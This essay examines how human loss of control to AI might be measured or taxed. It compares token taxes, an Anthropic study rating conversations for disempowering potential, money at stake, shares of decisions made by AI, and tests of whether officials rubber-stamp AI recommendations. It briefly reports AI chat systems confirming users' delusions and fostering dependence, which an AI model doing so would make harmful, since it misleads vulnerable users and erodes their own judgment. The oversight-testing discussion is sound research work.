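Several American politicians now want to tax tokens. Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a bill to do so with two colleagues on 7 August (*Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). The revenue would pay for housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). Casar had explained his choice of tax base in May, in an article quoted in Common Dreams' *Progressives Demand AI Tax to Prevent 'Great Depression Levels of Unemployment'*.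 If AI use grows quickly and drives layoffs, he wrote, revenue from the tax grows too, even if employers fire workers before AI companies show a profit. He wants tokens to track how much work AI does, which is different from tracking how much control people have lost.

In the most detailed proposal, *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) list the loss of human control, or gradual disempowerment, among four risks that a token tax could ease, along with fiscal crises, falling living standards and global inequality. They share Kulveit and colleagues' worry about states that no longer need their citizens' taxes, and they want the token tax in place before that happens. A token tax is an odd remedy for this, because it is itself revenue from AI. The problem is smaller under their proposal because the tax would fall only on final consumption, so the state would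 still need people with money to spend. But they do not base the tax rate on how much influence people lose, and they defend tokens as a measure of the economic value that AI displaces.

They defend a token tax by comparing it with a tax on computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the elementary arithmetic steps that chips perform. Suppose a model needs F operations to write a website's code in 1,000 tokens, and engineers then improve it so that it writes the same tokens with F/2 operations. The model displaces as much work as before, but a FLOP tax would fall by half. They argue that a token tax would stay the same.

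That holds for a fixed charge per token, but Irwin and colleagues describe a tax set as a percentage of the bill. A 10 percent tax on $1 of tokens is ten cents. If the cheaper computation cuts the price to 50 cents, the tax halves to five cents, as the FLOP tax would have. A percentage tax therefore measures the money spent on tokens. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, lists a token tax and an AI revenue tax separately.

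Economists have mostly studied these taxes for a different purpose. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, ask how governments could raise revenue if AI displaced most labour. They class a token tax on final users as a consumption tax, which they think suits an economy where people do little paid work but still consume most of the output. A compute tax on owning hardware is a tax on capital and would discourage investment, so they would mostly reserve it for a later stage, in which AI systems own much of the economy and use its output themselves. Both recommendations leave business use of AI untaxed in the earlier stage, because taxing what firms use in production makes production less efficient.

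That exemption would cover the wrong users if the charge were for lost control. Firms that replace their staff with AI systems are central to the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, yet under these designs they would pay nothing, while someone who asked a chatbot for a recipe would be taxed. Korinek and Lockwood say in a footnote that they do not analyse taxes meant to steer behaviour or to make companies bear the cost of harms. Elsewhere they note that taxes on labour-displacing technology, including token and compute taxes, could push innovation towards tools that raise workers' productivity. Their economics therefore does not rule out a steering tax on tokens, but the designers of such a tax would need their own reason to think that tokens measure the harm.

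There are several reasons to doubt that delegated decisions can be counted in tokens. Irwin and colleagues themselves write that tokens are "not a standard unit", because the count depends on the language and on the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into pieces). The word "Damascus" can be one token or four, and customers can't check which split a model used. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues show in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* that a provider paid by the token can profit from reporting more tokens than its model generated. A tax on tokens would also give the provider a reason to understate the count to the government.

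Irwin and colleagues propose that the cloud companies whose machines run the models should audit the token counts. If outside checks failed, the tax office would assume an average count for that type of model, and if that failed too, auditors would inspect the model's internal workings. They concede that nobody has yet solved the first two steps, so for now only the inspection, the most intrusive step, would work. A council that ran a freely available model on its own computers would have no invoice.

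Token counts also differ between languages for reasons unrelated to control. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* compares about 7,000 tokenizers trained across 97 languages and finds that the same text needs far more tokens in some languages than in others, even after controlling for vocabulary size and the amount and content of training data. A resident who applied for a boiler in one language could therefore be counted as losing several times as much control as a neighbour who applied in another. In *The Token Tax*, Lundin, Zhang and colleagues tested ten models in 16 African languages and found that accuracy fell as the number of tokens needed for a text rose. A flat charge per token would thus fall most heavily on people who already get the least accurate answers.

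Critics of token taxes also complain that tokens are a poor measure of value. The AI Daily Brief's *The Case for an AI Token Tax* (2026) summarises David Friedman's reply to the investor Mark Cuban, who had proposed a token tax. Friedman argues that a million tokens might produce spam or a careful legal analysis. He also says token prices have fallen roughly 200-fold a year for two years running, so a fixed charge would soon far exceed the price, and a charge that fell with prices would raise almost nothing. (The same newsletter describes prices as currently rising, so the trend may depend on which models one compares.) Friedman also expects American customers to switch to foreign providers to avoid the tax.

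The objection about prices matters for revenue but much less for a charge on harm. The EPA doesn't lower its social cost of carbon when coal gets cheaper, and if each token did a fixed amount of damage, a charge many times the token's price would be correct. The objection about spam and legal analysis still applies fully, because tokens measure the length of a text and control depends on how people use it. Suppose the grant software reads 3,000 tokens for each application. If it answers with a single word, it uses about 15 million tokens a year. If it also writes a 1,000-token explanation of each result, which an applicant could use in an appeal, it uses 20 million. By this measure the second system takes away a third more control, and a charge on tokens would give the council an incentive to drop the explanations.

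Token counts also don't distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces them. A translation tool that lets more residents apply could easily use more tokens than the program that refuses them. Tokens are an adequate measure of how much AI people use, which may be all a finance ministry needs.

### Counting only the troubling cases

Another approach is to count only the uses of AI in which something goes wrong. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, carried out with outside researchers, is the largest attempt so far. It analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service.

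The study measures "situational disempowerment." People are disempowered in this sense to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. For example, someone who cares about a forest but is short of time might have an AI draft a public comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment misstates their position, their action doesn't fit their values, even though they understood the facts and knew what they wanted.

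A transcript rarely shows a person's real values, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for disempowerment. A small model first screened out conversations with no relevance, such as purely technical work. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for each kind of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Where it found moderate or severe potential, it also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as users writing that they regretted sending an AI-drafted message.

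| Kind of distortion | An example of the severe level | Share of conversations rated severe | Share with signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The AI confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | The user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in many parts of life | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

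(The last column also draws on conversations rated moderate, so it isn't a subset of the column before it.) In a sample of 1.5 million, 0.076 percent is about 1,140 conversations. For a service with 100 million conversations a day, Sharma and colleagues estimate 76,000 daily cases of severe potential for distorted beliefs. They also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely, including emotional attachment to the AI and treating it as an authority. At the severe level, the most common condition was vulnerability, such as an acute personal crisis, which appeared in about one conversation in 300.

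About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with roughly 5 percent of those about health or about society and culture, and under 1 percent of those about software development. Software development made up about 40 percent of all use, so a plain count of conversations would have consisted largely of programming help. A regulator could instead use rates like these as emission factors are used for fuel, multiplying the number of conversations on each subject by the rate for that subject. Under this method, 1,000 conversations about relationships would count as about 80 cases and 1,000 about software as fewer than ten. The rates could come from periodic samples, so the provider would not need to judge every conversation.

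The troubling case also has weaknesses as a unit. One is that its severity levels are only ranked, so cases of different severity can't be added together unless someone assigns weights that set how many mild cases equal a severe one.

The count also depends on how a user's decisions are split between conversations. The study rated each conversation in isolation, and its severe level for actions requires that someone hand over many decisions across several parts of life. A user who asks the AI what to say to a partner, an employer and a doctor in one long conversation could rate as severe, while the same questions in three separate conversations might produce three milder ratings. A provider that paid for each severe case could therefore cut its bill by limiting the length of conversations, and its users would depend on it just as much.

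Measurement error is a more serious problem for a charge than for research. The researchers report that over 95 percent of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but that standard accepts a moderate case rated as severe. Severe cases are so rare that wrongly rating one conversation in 2,000 as severe would explain 750 of the 1,140. The screening step also missed about a tenth of the conversations rated moderate or severe. The researchers warn against reading their results as precise estimates, and the results come from a single company's product.

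Complaints from users would not correct the count. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got higher approval than average, as did those in which users had visibly adopted false beliefs. Approval fell below average only where people had acted on the AI's judgment and come to regret it. The researchers also tested a preference model, which companies use in training to predict which answers people prefer. They used it to pick the best of up to 32 responses to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. This barely changed the share of disempowering answers, which suggests that ordinary training doesn't strongly discourage them.

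Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share of rated conversations with troubling features rose, with a sharp increase around June 2025. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but users may also have grown more willing to confide in an AI, or more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings. A provider that paid per case would owe more whichever explanation was right, even if its product had not changed.

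The study's definition also limits its use as a measure of collective control. Sharma and colleagues look at a person in a given situation and leave aside lost abilities that don't affect it, so they don't regard someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation as disempowered. They do think individual harm could lead to a collective loss of control. If teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, and the people in those teams have stopped acting on their own values, economically and culturally important work could drift away from what humans want. Their count would include some of that drift if it showed in chat conversations, but it would include nothing from the council with the grant system, where applicants send in a form and receive a result, and the officials who once knew how to decide a case have left.

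## Does the money at stake show how much control is given up?

Counting money would bring the council's grant system back into the accounts, because the system pays out £4 million a year whether or not anyone discusses it with a chatbot. The council's ledger already records the amount. The total also doesn't depend on how decisions are counted. Over two years, the council pays out £8 million whether that is treated as one decision or 40,000, and splitting a £10,000 grant into ten stages doesn't change the amount spent.

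Weighting decisions by money also distinguishes a £60 parking permit from a £10,000 roof, which a plain count of decisions would treat as equal. Amounts in pounds can be added across schools, hospitals and private companies. False figures are fairly easy to catch because the payer and the recipient both record the payment, as with fuel bills.

### What AI systems already spend

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much AI systems spend without supervision. They also suggest tracking AI's share of gross domestic product (GDP), the total value an economy produces in a year, as a category separate from labour and capital. Workers' pay has stayed at around 60 percent of US GDP for over a century, so it would be easy to notice if AI's share grew at its expense.

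In 2026, Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* gave figures on spending by AI agents, which are programs that act for a person or company. Using data from the analytics firm Artemis, it covers x402, a system through which one program can pay another for data or computing time. Between May 2025 and 21 April 2026, x402 carried about $15 million in 109.6 million payments, excluding test payments and sham trades that the analysts identified. That is roughly three years of the council's grants. The average payment was about 14 cents, although Visa describes it as a fraction of a cent. Forkast interprets the same figures to mean that about 95 percent of the activity is sub-cent signalling or very small purchases. If 95 percent of the payments were under a cent, the other 5 percent would make up more than 90 percent of the money, so the number of payments and the dollar total would reflect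 almost entirely different payments.

Consumer spending through agents is growing fast from a very low base. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that daily spending through the payment company Stripe's wallet for agents rose nearly 80-fold between early September and mid-November 2026, but Stripe has not published the sums. At Uber, agents placed about 500 of some 320 million trips and orders in the last week of October. Mastercard, which has an interest in the market, forecasts £370 billion a year of AI-driven consumer spending by 2030, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard*. Sellers can hardly measure this spending yet. In the survey behind PYMNTS's *The Agent Advantage*, no merchant with its own site or app could consistently trace visits from AI tools to completed sales, and 12 percent couldn't tell agents from people at all.

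It is also unclear which of this spending is unsupervised. In *Visaに聞く「エージェンティックコマース」の現在地* (2026), a Visa executive told Mynavi News that a shopper uses a biometric check to approve an instruction such as "one pair of shoes for $200", and the agent can't spend more than that. The shopper has set the purpose and the limit, but the agent may have picked the shoes. Most people seem to want at least this much supervision. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) cites a survey by the identity company Okta in which 67 percent of consumers said they were unlikely to let an agent complete a purchase without review.

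The Visa executive expects people to hand over routine payments first, such as phone and electricity bills. These would count in full as unsupervised spending, though there is almost nothing to decide about an electricity bill except whether to pay it. According to Kantar research reported by Inc. Russia, two-thirds of shoppers use AI at least sometimes to choose products, while more than half prefer to make the final decision themselves. Purchases where the shopper makes the final decision would not count at all, even if the AI had narrowed a thousand products down to two.

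Spending totals can also count the same money twice. If a traveller's AI agent pays £500 to a hotel's agent, which pays £100 of it to a laundry's agent, AI systems have spent £600 on £500 worth of services. GDP avoids this because it counts only the value each business adds.

But AI's share of GDP depends on what AI costs. Suppose a company replaces clerks who earned £3 million a year with software that costs £300,000. The supplier's income rises by £300,000, and the other £2.7 million goes to the company's owners or customers. If the supplier then halves its price, AI's measured share of GDP halves too, though the software still does all the clerks' work. An accountant could credit the software with the whole £3 million, but only by estimating what the clerks would have produced. AI's share of GDP is useful for tracking how much income people still earn from work, which matters because income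 gives people influence. It is much less useful for measuring how much control one company gave up.

### A large sum can carry a small stake

The sum is the money a decision concerns, and the stake is the difference in value between its options. Suppose a pension fund lets an AI system choose between two portfolios for its £400 million, and analysts expect one to be worth 0.1 percent, or about £400,000, more than the other after a year. Suppose also that a hospital lets another system choose how to spend £20 million, and the better option would do £15 million more good than the worse one. The hospital's decision involves a smaller sum but a larger stake.

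| Delegated decision | Sum | Stake | Charge at 1% of the sum | Charge at 1% of the stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund chooses a portfolio | £400 million | £0.4 million | £4 million | £4,000 |
| Hospital chooses a project | £20 million | £15 million | £200,000 | £150,000 |

The fund gives up 20 times as much control as the hospital if we measure control by the sum, but the hospital gives up 37.5 times as much as the fund if we measure it by the stake. A charge on the sum would also cost the fund ten times the most it could gain from a perfect choice, so the fund wouldn't delegate even to a system that was certain to choose better. The stake is the better guide to how much a decision matters, because most of the £400 million would still be there whichever portfolio the system chose.

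The stake is harder to measure than the sum, though, because it depends on what the rejected option would have been worth, which nobody observes. Whoever estimates the stake can therefore skew it, much as investors could overstate the emissions their projects prevented. A fund that wanted a lower charge could present its decision as a choice between two nearly identical portfolios.

The stake also depends on everything the system can do. If the fund's software has permission to move all the money into one risky company, the fund could lose most of the £400 million, so the stake is close to the full sum. Spending caps therefore reduce the stake. According to Digiday, Walmart lets customers limit an agent to $50, $100 or $200, so a bad choice can cost them no more than that.

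Stakes measured in pounds can't simply be added when the decisions depend on each other. Suppose a scanner and the trained staff to run it would together do £15 million of good for a hospital, but either alone would do none. If the staff are coming, the decision to buy the scanner has a stake of £15 million, and if the scanner is coming, the decision to hire the staff does too. Adding the two stakes gives £30 million, twice the good that the hospital could lose.

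### Power in proportion to stakes

A larger stake may make a delegation more serious because people should have more say where they have more to lose. Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) argue in *Democracy and Proportionality* that power over a decision should be proportional to each person's stake in it. They measure stakes by how the options affect human flourishing, which they contrast with narrow financial interests. On their account, equal votes suit national elections because citizens have roughly equal stakes in them. They would also have towns settle local matters and each person decide alone what to believe.

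They support the principle with a theorem about voting. Suppose 60 residents would each gain 1 unit of wellbeing if the council closed a road, and 40 would each lose 5. A simple majority closes the road by 60 to 40. If each vote counts in proportion to the voter's stake, the road stays open by 200 to 60, and the residents as a whole are better off. More generally, let Iᵢ(x) stand for how well person i's interests fare under option x, and let f be a function that can give extra weight to people who are badly off. In a choice between x and y, each person's vote has the weight

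wᵢ = |f(Iᵢ(x)) − f(Iᵢ(y))|

If everyone votes for their own interests, x beats y exactly when the sum of f(Iᵢ(x)) is greater than the sum of f(Iᵢ(y)). The vote therefore picks the better option by that standard, and it can't produce cycles in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2023) give related support in *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates*. Without information about how much voters stand to gain or lose, the winner of a vote can fall short of the best option by any amount. They prove limits on this shortfall when voters are weighted by their stakes.

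Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that people can know the stakes of a decision and still need a vote to settle it, because stakes measure how strongly a decision affects people, not which option they favour. This is useful for setting a charge, since an analyst may know that one of two treatments will work, and that choosing correctly is worth £15 million, without knowing which treatment it is.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey also insist on measuring stakes separately for each pair of options. A resident may care a great deal whether the council picks A or B but hardly at all whether it picks B or C, and an average would be wrong for both pairs. So a delegation that involves fifty options has no single stake until someone chooses a convention, such as comparing the best option with the worst, or with what would otherwise have happened.

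Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, agree that votes should be proportional to stakes but object to building a theory of justice into the weights. Disadvantaged voters might use their extra votes to elect someone whose policies leave them worse off, and so get even more votes at the next election. Angell and Huseby also think that people who disagree about justice should settle that disagreement together. They add that, on Brighouse and Fleurbaey's view, two equally well-off people would get equal weight even if a decision affected one of them far more. This objection doesn't seem to fit the formula, in which a person's weight depends on how much the decision changes their situation.

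Other writers doubt that power should follow stakes in each decision. Angell and Huseby discuss a proposal by Goodin and Tanasoca to give everyone the same total amount of voting power, which each person could spread over the decisions that affect them. *Having Enough of a Say* (2025) defends the view that grave political inequalities are wrong because some people don't have enough of a say, even if an equal say isn't required. If that is right, a measure of lost control shouldn't count every pound at stake equally. Losing some influence might do no harm while people still had enough, and a great deal of harm once they fell below that level. Tanasoca (2025), in *Proportionality in its place*, considers leaving votes unweighted and asking citizens to weigh everyone's claims by their stakes when making up their minds. An AI system that did this weighing for them could take over much of the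 decision even though everyone kept an unweighted vote.

Even if the proportionality principle is correct, it concerns who should hold power, not how much power has moved. Suppose two hospital boards face the same £15 million choice. One asks an AI system to work out the cost of each option and then makes the choice itself, while the other lets the system choose. The stake is £15 million in both cases, but only the second board has given up the decision.

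### Decisions that no market prices

Some of the most serious delegations involve hardly any money. Suppose the councillors ask an AI system to draft the rule for cancelling the grant contract, and they adopt its draft without noticing that it raises the majority needed from one half to two-thirds. This change could prevent future councillors from taking the scheme back, but measures based on spending would barely register it, because it costs only a few hundred pounds in staff time and no one buys or sells voting rules.

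An economist could still value the rule through the decisions it affects. If there is a one in ten chance that the new rule blocks a cancellation worth £2 million to residents, its expected cost is £200,000. The EPA prices carbon dioxide in a similar way, by tracing the later effects of a ton. This method works well when someone can list the later effects, but much less well for a voting rule that may last for decades and apply to choices nobody has thought of yet. If the council paid this cost and also a charge on each later decision, it might pay twice for the same loss.

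Brighouse and Fleurbaey's broader idea of a stake can include interests that markets leave out, such as people's interest in conducting their own lives and in having others recognise them as capable of doing so. But an analyst who converted those interests into pounds would first have to judge how much they matter, and the amount would only reflect that judgment. Kulveit and colleagues avoid the conversion by proposing separate indicators for culture and politics, such as the proportion of widely consumed content that humans create and the role of AI in forming policy. That seems more honest, but it gives up the common unit that made money attractive as a measure.

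### Whose pounds count

Economists often value something by people's willingness to pay, the most they would give up to get it, which depends on how much money they have. Suppose the council must send lorries down one of two streets. Twenty rich households on the first street would each pay £1,000 to keep the lorries away, or £20,000 in total. A hundred poor households on the second would each pay £100, or £10,000 in total. A council that went by willingness to pay would send the lorries past the poor households, although this would expose five times as many households to the noise.

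Angell and Huseby's principle of proportional votes could give wealthy property owners more votes. They reply that there is "no necessary connection" between the money at stake and the strength of someone's interest. A small group of poor people who stand to lose a site important to their way of life may have more at stake than a billionaire with an investment nearby. Angell and Huseby also think autonomy matters more to those who have little of it. Their reply defends proportional votes well, but only because they stop measuring stakes in money.

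A compromise is to keep pounds but count them for more when poorer people lose them. Suppose an analyst measures a loss by how much it reduces the square root of a household's income. If a household on £10,000 loses £1,000, the square root falls from 100 to about 94.9, a drop of 5.1. If a household on £250,000 loses the same amount, it falls from 500 to about 499, a drop of 1. A pound therefore counts roughly five times as much for the poorer household. With a logarithm instead, it would count about 26 times as much.

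Both functions are reasonable, and the accounts contain no reason to prefer one, so someone has to choose. The adjusted total no longer matches any ledger, so auditors can't check it directly against what people paid.

### Better decisions, less say

A delegation can raise the value of outcomes and still take a decision out of people's hands. The theory of delegation is useful here because it states exactly what the money measures. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, ask when someone should hand a choice to an agent that may know more but want something slightly different. When both would face the same choices, they compare the expected cost of each one's mistakes:

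expected loss = the sum, over possible situations, of (chance of the situation × chance of a mistake in it × cost of the mistake)

This is a simplified version of their formula, which also covers gambles of many sizes. In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to be worth −5, 3 or 8 to her. Its average value is 2, so if she decides alone, she always opens it. This is a mistake only when the box is worth −5, so her expected loss is about 1.67. Her agent, Bob, knows more because he sees one value that the box doesn't contain. But he also overvalues every box by 4 or undervalues it by 3, with equal probability. His mistakes would give Alice an expected loss of 1.75, so she does slightly better by deciding herself. If Bob wanted what Alice wants, her expected loss would be 1.33, and she would gain about 0.33 by delegating.

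To apply the same method to the hospital, suppose its board would choose the worse project 20 percent of the time and the AI system would do so 10 percent of the time. With a stake of £15 million, the board's mistakes would cost £3 million on average and the system's would cost £1.5 million, so delegating is worth £1.5 million. A charge equal to the value lost would be negative, so the government would have to pay the hospital to delegate. Yet if the board can't overrule the system, its decisiveness, which is Barry's term for how much trying improves its chances, has fallen to zero, and its better results come from luck.

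The stake is useful as a measure of exposure, because no mistake in this choice can cost more than £15 million. Herrmann and colleagues show that delegating every kind of decision requires near-perfect agreement between the agent's values and one's own, whereas delegating one particular kind can be worthwhile despite moderate differences. They also stress that an AI system may have options that people lack, so it may face different decisions after it takes over. If the hospital calculated the stake from its board's old options, the figure could therefore be too low.

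Their comparison has no separate term for the value of keeping control, but one could be added. Alice might put a value c on deciding for herself and delegate only if the gain exceeds c. With the well-meaning Bob, she would keep the decision if c were more than 0.33. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's interest in conducting one's own life would be a reason to set c above zero. But the councillors are trying to find c, and they can't work it out from the payoffs from the box.

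Someone could also argue that control matters only because it protects people from bad outcomes later, so money could measure its value. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that an update makes the hospital's system choose the worse project every time, and that the board can no longer take the decision back. The system's expected loss rises from £1.5 million to about £2.2 million, still below the board's £3 million. This calculation includes the protective value of control for that one choice. To extend it over several years, an analyst would need to know how likely the board is to notice the fault and whether it could resume deciding, neither of which depends on the size of the stake.

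The stake could still serve as a weight, multiplied by the fall in people's chance of deciding the outcome. If the second hospital's board used to decide every such case and now decides one in ten, the figure is £15 million × 0.9, or £13.5 million. If the pension fund's trustees gave up their choice entirely, the figure is £0.4 million. The first hospital, which used AI to cost its options and left the choice to its board, would score zero as long as the board still judged the options for itself.

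## Does the share of decisions made by AI show who is in control?

Multiplying a stake by the fall in people's chance of deciding requires knowing how often people still decide. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the fraction of a company's major decisions that AI systems primarily make. The website *Tracking AI Influence* collects indicators with a similar purpose for the economy, culture and government. Shares are convenient because they run from 0 to 1 for organisations of any size, and people already use them to discuss income and markets.

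The words "major" and "primarily" both need a definition. Suppose the council's members settle 20 policy questions a year while the grant system decides 5,000 applications. If only the policy questions are major, the AI share is zero, but if the applications count too, it is 99.6 percent. Suppose also that "primarily" means more than half, and that the software's contribution to each decision could be measured. A company where the software contributed 49 percent to every decision would report an AI share of zero, and one where it contributed 51 percent would report 100 percent.

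### What goes in the denominator

The shares that companies can already report depend heavily on which decisions they include and whom they credit with making them. In April 2025, Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company, told investors that well over 30 percent of the code checked in at Google involved people accepting suggestions from AI. An accountant could record AI's share as more than 30 percent, because software proposed that code, or as zero, because an engineer accepted each suggestion. At Uber, AI agents placed about one in 640,000 of a week's trips and orders. But Uber's own software chooses which driver to offer each trip to and calculates the fare, so its share of those choices is close to 100 percent.

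Other fields have the same difficulty. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) describes financial markets as running largely on algorithmic trading. But a person may have chosen what to sell before an algorithm chose when to sell it. Suppose a content filter checks a million posts and removes 100, and moderators remove another 100 after complaints. The filter accounts for 50 percent of removals but more than 99.9 percent of posts checked. Similarly, if hiring software turns down 990 of 1,000 applicants and a manager picks one of the remaining ten, the software has made 99 percent of the rejections and none of the appointments.

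The AI share of decisions can also rise without people losing any control. Suppose a company's managers make 1,000 decisions a year and AI makes none. The company then installs AI software that adjusts the temperature in its warehouse 9,000 times a year, which nobody did before. The AI share goes from 0 to 90 percent, though the managers still make the same 1,000 decisions.

The AI share can also fall without AI losing any control. If the managers hand software 100 of the company's 1,000 decisions, all on hiring and pay, the AI share is 10 percent. If the company then asks staff to sign for 1,000 deliveries that nobody used to check, the share drops to 5 percent, but the software still makes the same hiring and pay decisions.

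New machine decisions should count when machines and people compete for the same thing. If a town has ten building plots for sale and AI-run companies buy nine, people lose the use of those nine, and AI's 90 percent share fairly describes the loss. The share is meaningful because the amount of land limits the number of purchases. The number of applicants likewise limits the number of decisions about the council's grants, so the share that software makes is also meaningful. A share is much less meaningful for a whole company or country, where anybody can create more decisions.

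Statisticians who measure inflation have a similar problem, and they deal with it by pricing a fixed basket of goods. An analyst could likewise list the decisions that people made in a base year and track how many of them AI systems now make. The warehouse thermostat would then not affect the measured share. But the list would become outdated, and it would leave out new kinds of decision, such as how to configure the AI systems, which may be among the most important.

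### The price of moving a share

A share is also a poor basis for a per-act price, because the effect of one act depends on how many decisions everybody else makes. Let N be the number of all decisions and A the number that AI systems make, so that the AI share is s = A/N. Then one act changes s as follows:

an AI system takes over an existing human decision: + 1/N

an AI system makes a decision that nobody made before: + (1 − s)/(N + 1)

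a person makes a decision that nobody made before: − s/(N + 1)

Suppose a government judges that moving from no AI decisions to only AI decisions would do £1 billion of harm, rising in proportion to AI's share, and charges for each decision handed to AI on that basis. If the country makes 10 million decisions a year, the charge is £100 per decision, and a council that hands over its 5,000 grant decisions owes £500,000. If companies then add machine decisions until the total reaches 10 billion, the charge falls to 10p and the council owes £500, although its residents have no more say than before. A carbon price also depends on what others have emitted, but an extra billion tons from a neighbour would not reduce the price of the next ton to almost nothing.

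The warehouse shows the same effect within one company. The first of its 9,000 new machine decisions raises the AI share by about 0.1 percentage points and the last by about 0.001 points, so identical decisions would count 100 times as much at the start as at the end. Shares from different organisations also can't simply be added together. If AI makes half of 100 decisions in one office and nine-tenths of 10,000 in another, the combined share is 89.6 percent, and calculating it requires both totals.

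The third line of the formula makes it easy to cheat. When AI makes 90 percent of decisions, inventing a trivial decision for a person to make lowers the AI share nine-tenths as much as giving a real decision back to a person. A company could therefore cancel most of its charge by asking staff to sign for more deliveries.

### Adoption is not displacement

Even with a fixed denominator, a high AI share may be a good thing. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* makes this objection to many of the proposed indicators. If everyone used AI to write all their code, they would not necessarily be disempowered in an important sense, and many people would welcome the help. The post contrasts this with making art. An artist who can produce the particular picture they have in mind is empowered, whereas prompting a current image generator and choosing among the results is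 closer to curating.

A commenter on the post adds that musical instruments let people compose music they could hardly compose with their voices alone. The pianist at a recital decides what the audience hears, even though the piano makes all the sound and so has a 100 percent share by a count of notes.

The post suggests interpreting adoption figures alongside other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI in a given way. Researchers could also ask people whether they feel disempowered, or check how well they can predict what a system will do. The most concrete suggestion is a test for rubber-stamping, where people approve AI decisions without examining them. An investigator would send overseers some cases they ought to flag and count how many they miss.

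An investigator can plant bad recommendations to find differences between councils with the same override rate, which is how often people reject or change what an AI system recommends. Suppose officials in two councils each override 2 percent of recommendations. In the first council, the software is wrong 2 percent of the time and the officials catch every error. In the second, it is wrong 20 percent of the time and they catch a tenth of the errors. If the investigator plants 100 bad recommendations in each council, officials in the first should catch nearly all of them and officials in the second about ten.

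A regulator could build a unit from the results. If officials caught 90 of 100 planted cases, the regulator could count 10 percent of the year's 5,000 grant decisions, or 500, as unsupervised. If they caught only ten, the count would be 4,500. The regulator could add these counts across councils that handle similar kinds of cases. A council could lower its count by hiring attentive officials, but not by asking for meaningless signatures.

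Another commenter, who researches failures of oversight, thinks the test would catch many problems but would be biased towards errors that investigators expect and can easily stage. For example, it is much easier to plant a missing income statement than a scoring rule that slightly disadvantages tenants in every case. The commenter also points out that oversight by capable officials can still fail for institutional reasons. Officials may notice a bad recommendation but let it pass because they fear liability if they intervene, or they may report it to a department that takes months to respond. A council that paid the charge would also have a reason to plant easy cases, so somebody independent would have to write them.

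High override rates are as ambiguous as low ones. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) mentions intensive care units, where so many alarms require no response that staff suffer "alarm fatigue", and bank systems that flag too many honest payments as fraud. Staff who dismiss most of these warnings may be right nearly every time, or they may have stopped checking them. In 2011 the Swiss bank UBS lost more than $2 billion through unauthorised trading, and an inquiry found that the bank had not acted on an earlier warning from its internal systems. Whether ignoring that warning was unreasonable depends on how many previous warnings had been false, which an override rate alone does not show.

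### Dividing up a single decision

To say that an AI system "primarily" made a decision, an analyst needs a way to divide one decision between a person and a machine. Douer and Meyer propose a measure based on entropy, which is the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. If an outcome Z takes the value z with probability p(z), its entropy is

H(Z) = − Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. An outcome that goes one way 90 percent of the time has about 0.47 bits, and a certain outcome has none. Now let Y stand for everything that the automated system took in, worked out and recommended. H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains, on average, for someone who already knows Y. The human share of responsibility is

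human share = H(Z | Y) ÷ H(Z)

This measure of the human share attributes to the person any uncertainty left after accounting for the machine. It assumes that no other noise enters between the machine's output and the final result. The human share is 0 if the machine's part fully determines the outcome, and 1 if knowing the machine's part does not help predict the outcome at all.

Suppose the grant software recommends approving half of all applications. An official follows the recommendation in 95 percent of cases and does the opposite in the other 5 percent, chosen at random. For now, let Y be only the recommendation.

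Half the applications still end in approval, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Someone who knows the recommendation will predict the outcome correctly 95 percent of the time, and the uncertainty left is

−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.070 + 0.216 = 0.286 bits

The official's share is therefore 0.286 ÷ 1, or about 29 percent. The same calculation for other override rates gives the following.

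| Share of recommendations reversed at random | Human share |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 5% | 29% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 100% | 0% |

The human share rises quickly with the first few reversals because a rare reversal carries a lot of information. An official who reverses half the recommendations counts as fully responsible, because her decisions are as unpredictable as coin tosses. One who reverses all of them counts as having no responsibility, because her decisions can be predicted perfectly from the recommendations.

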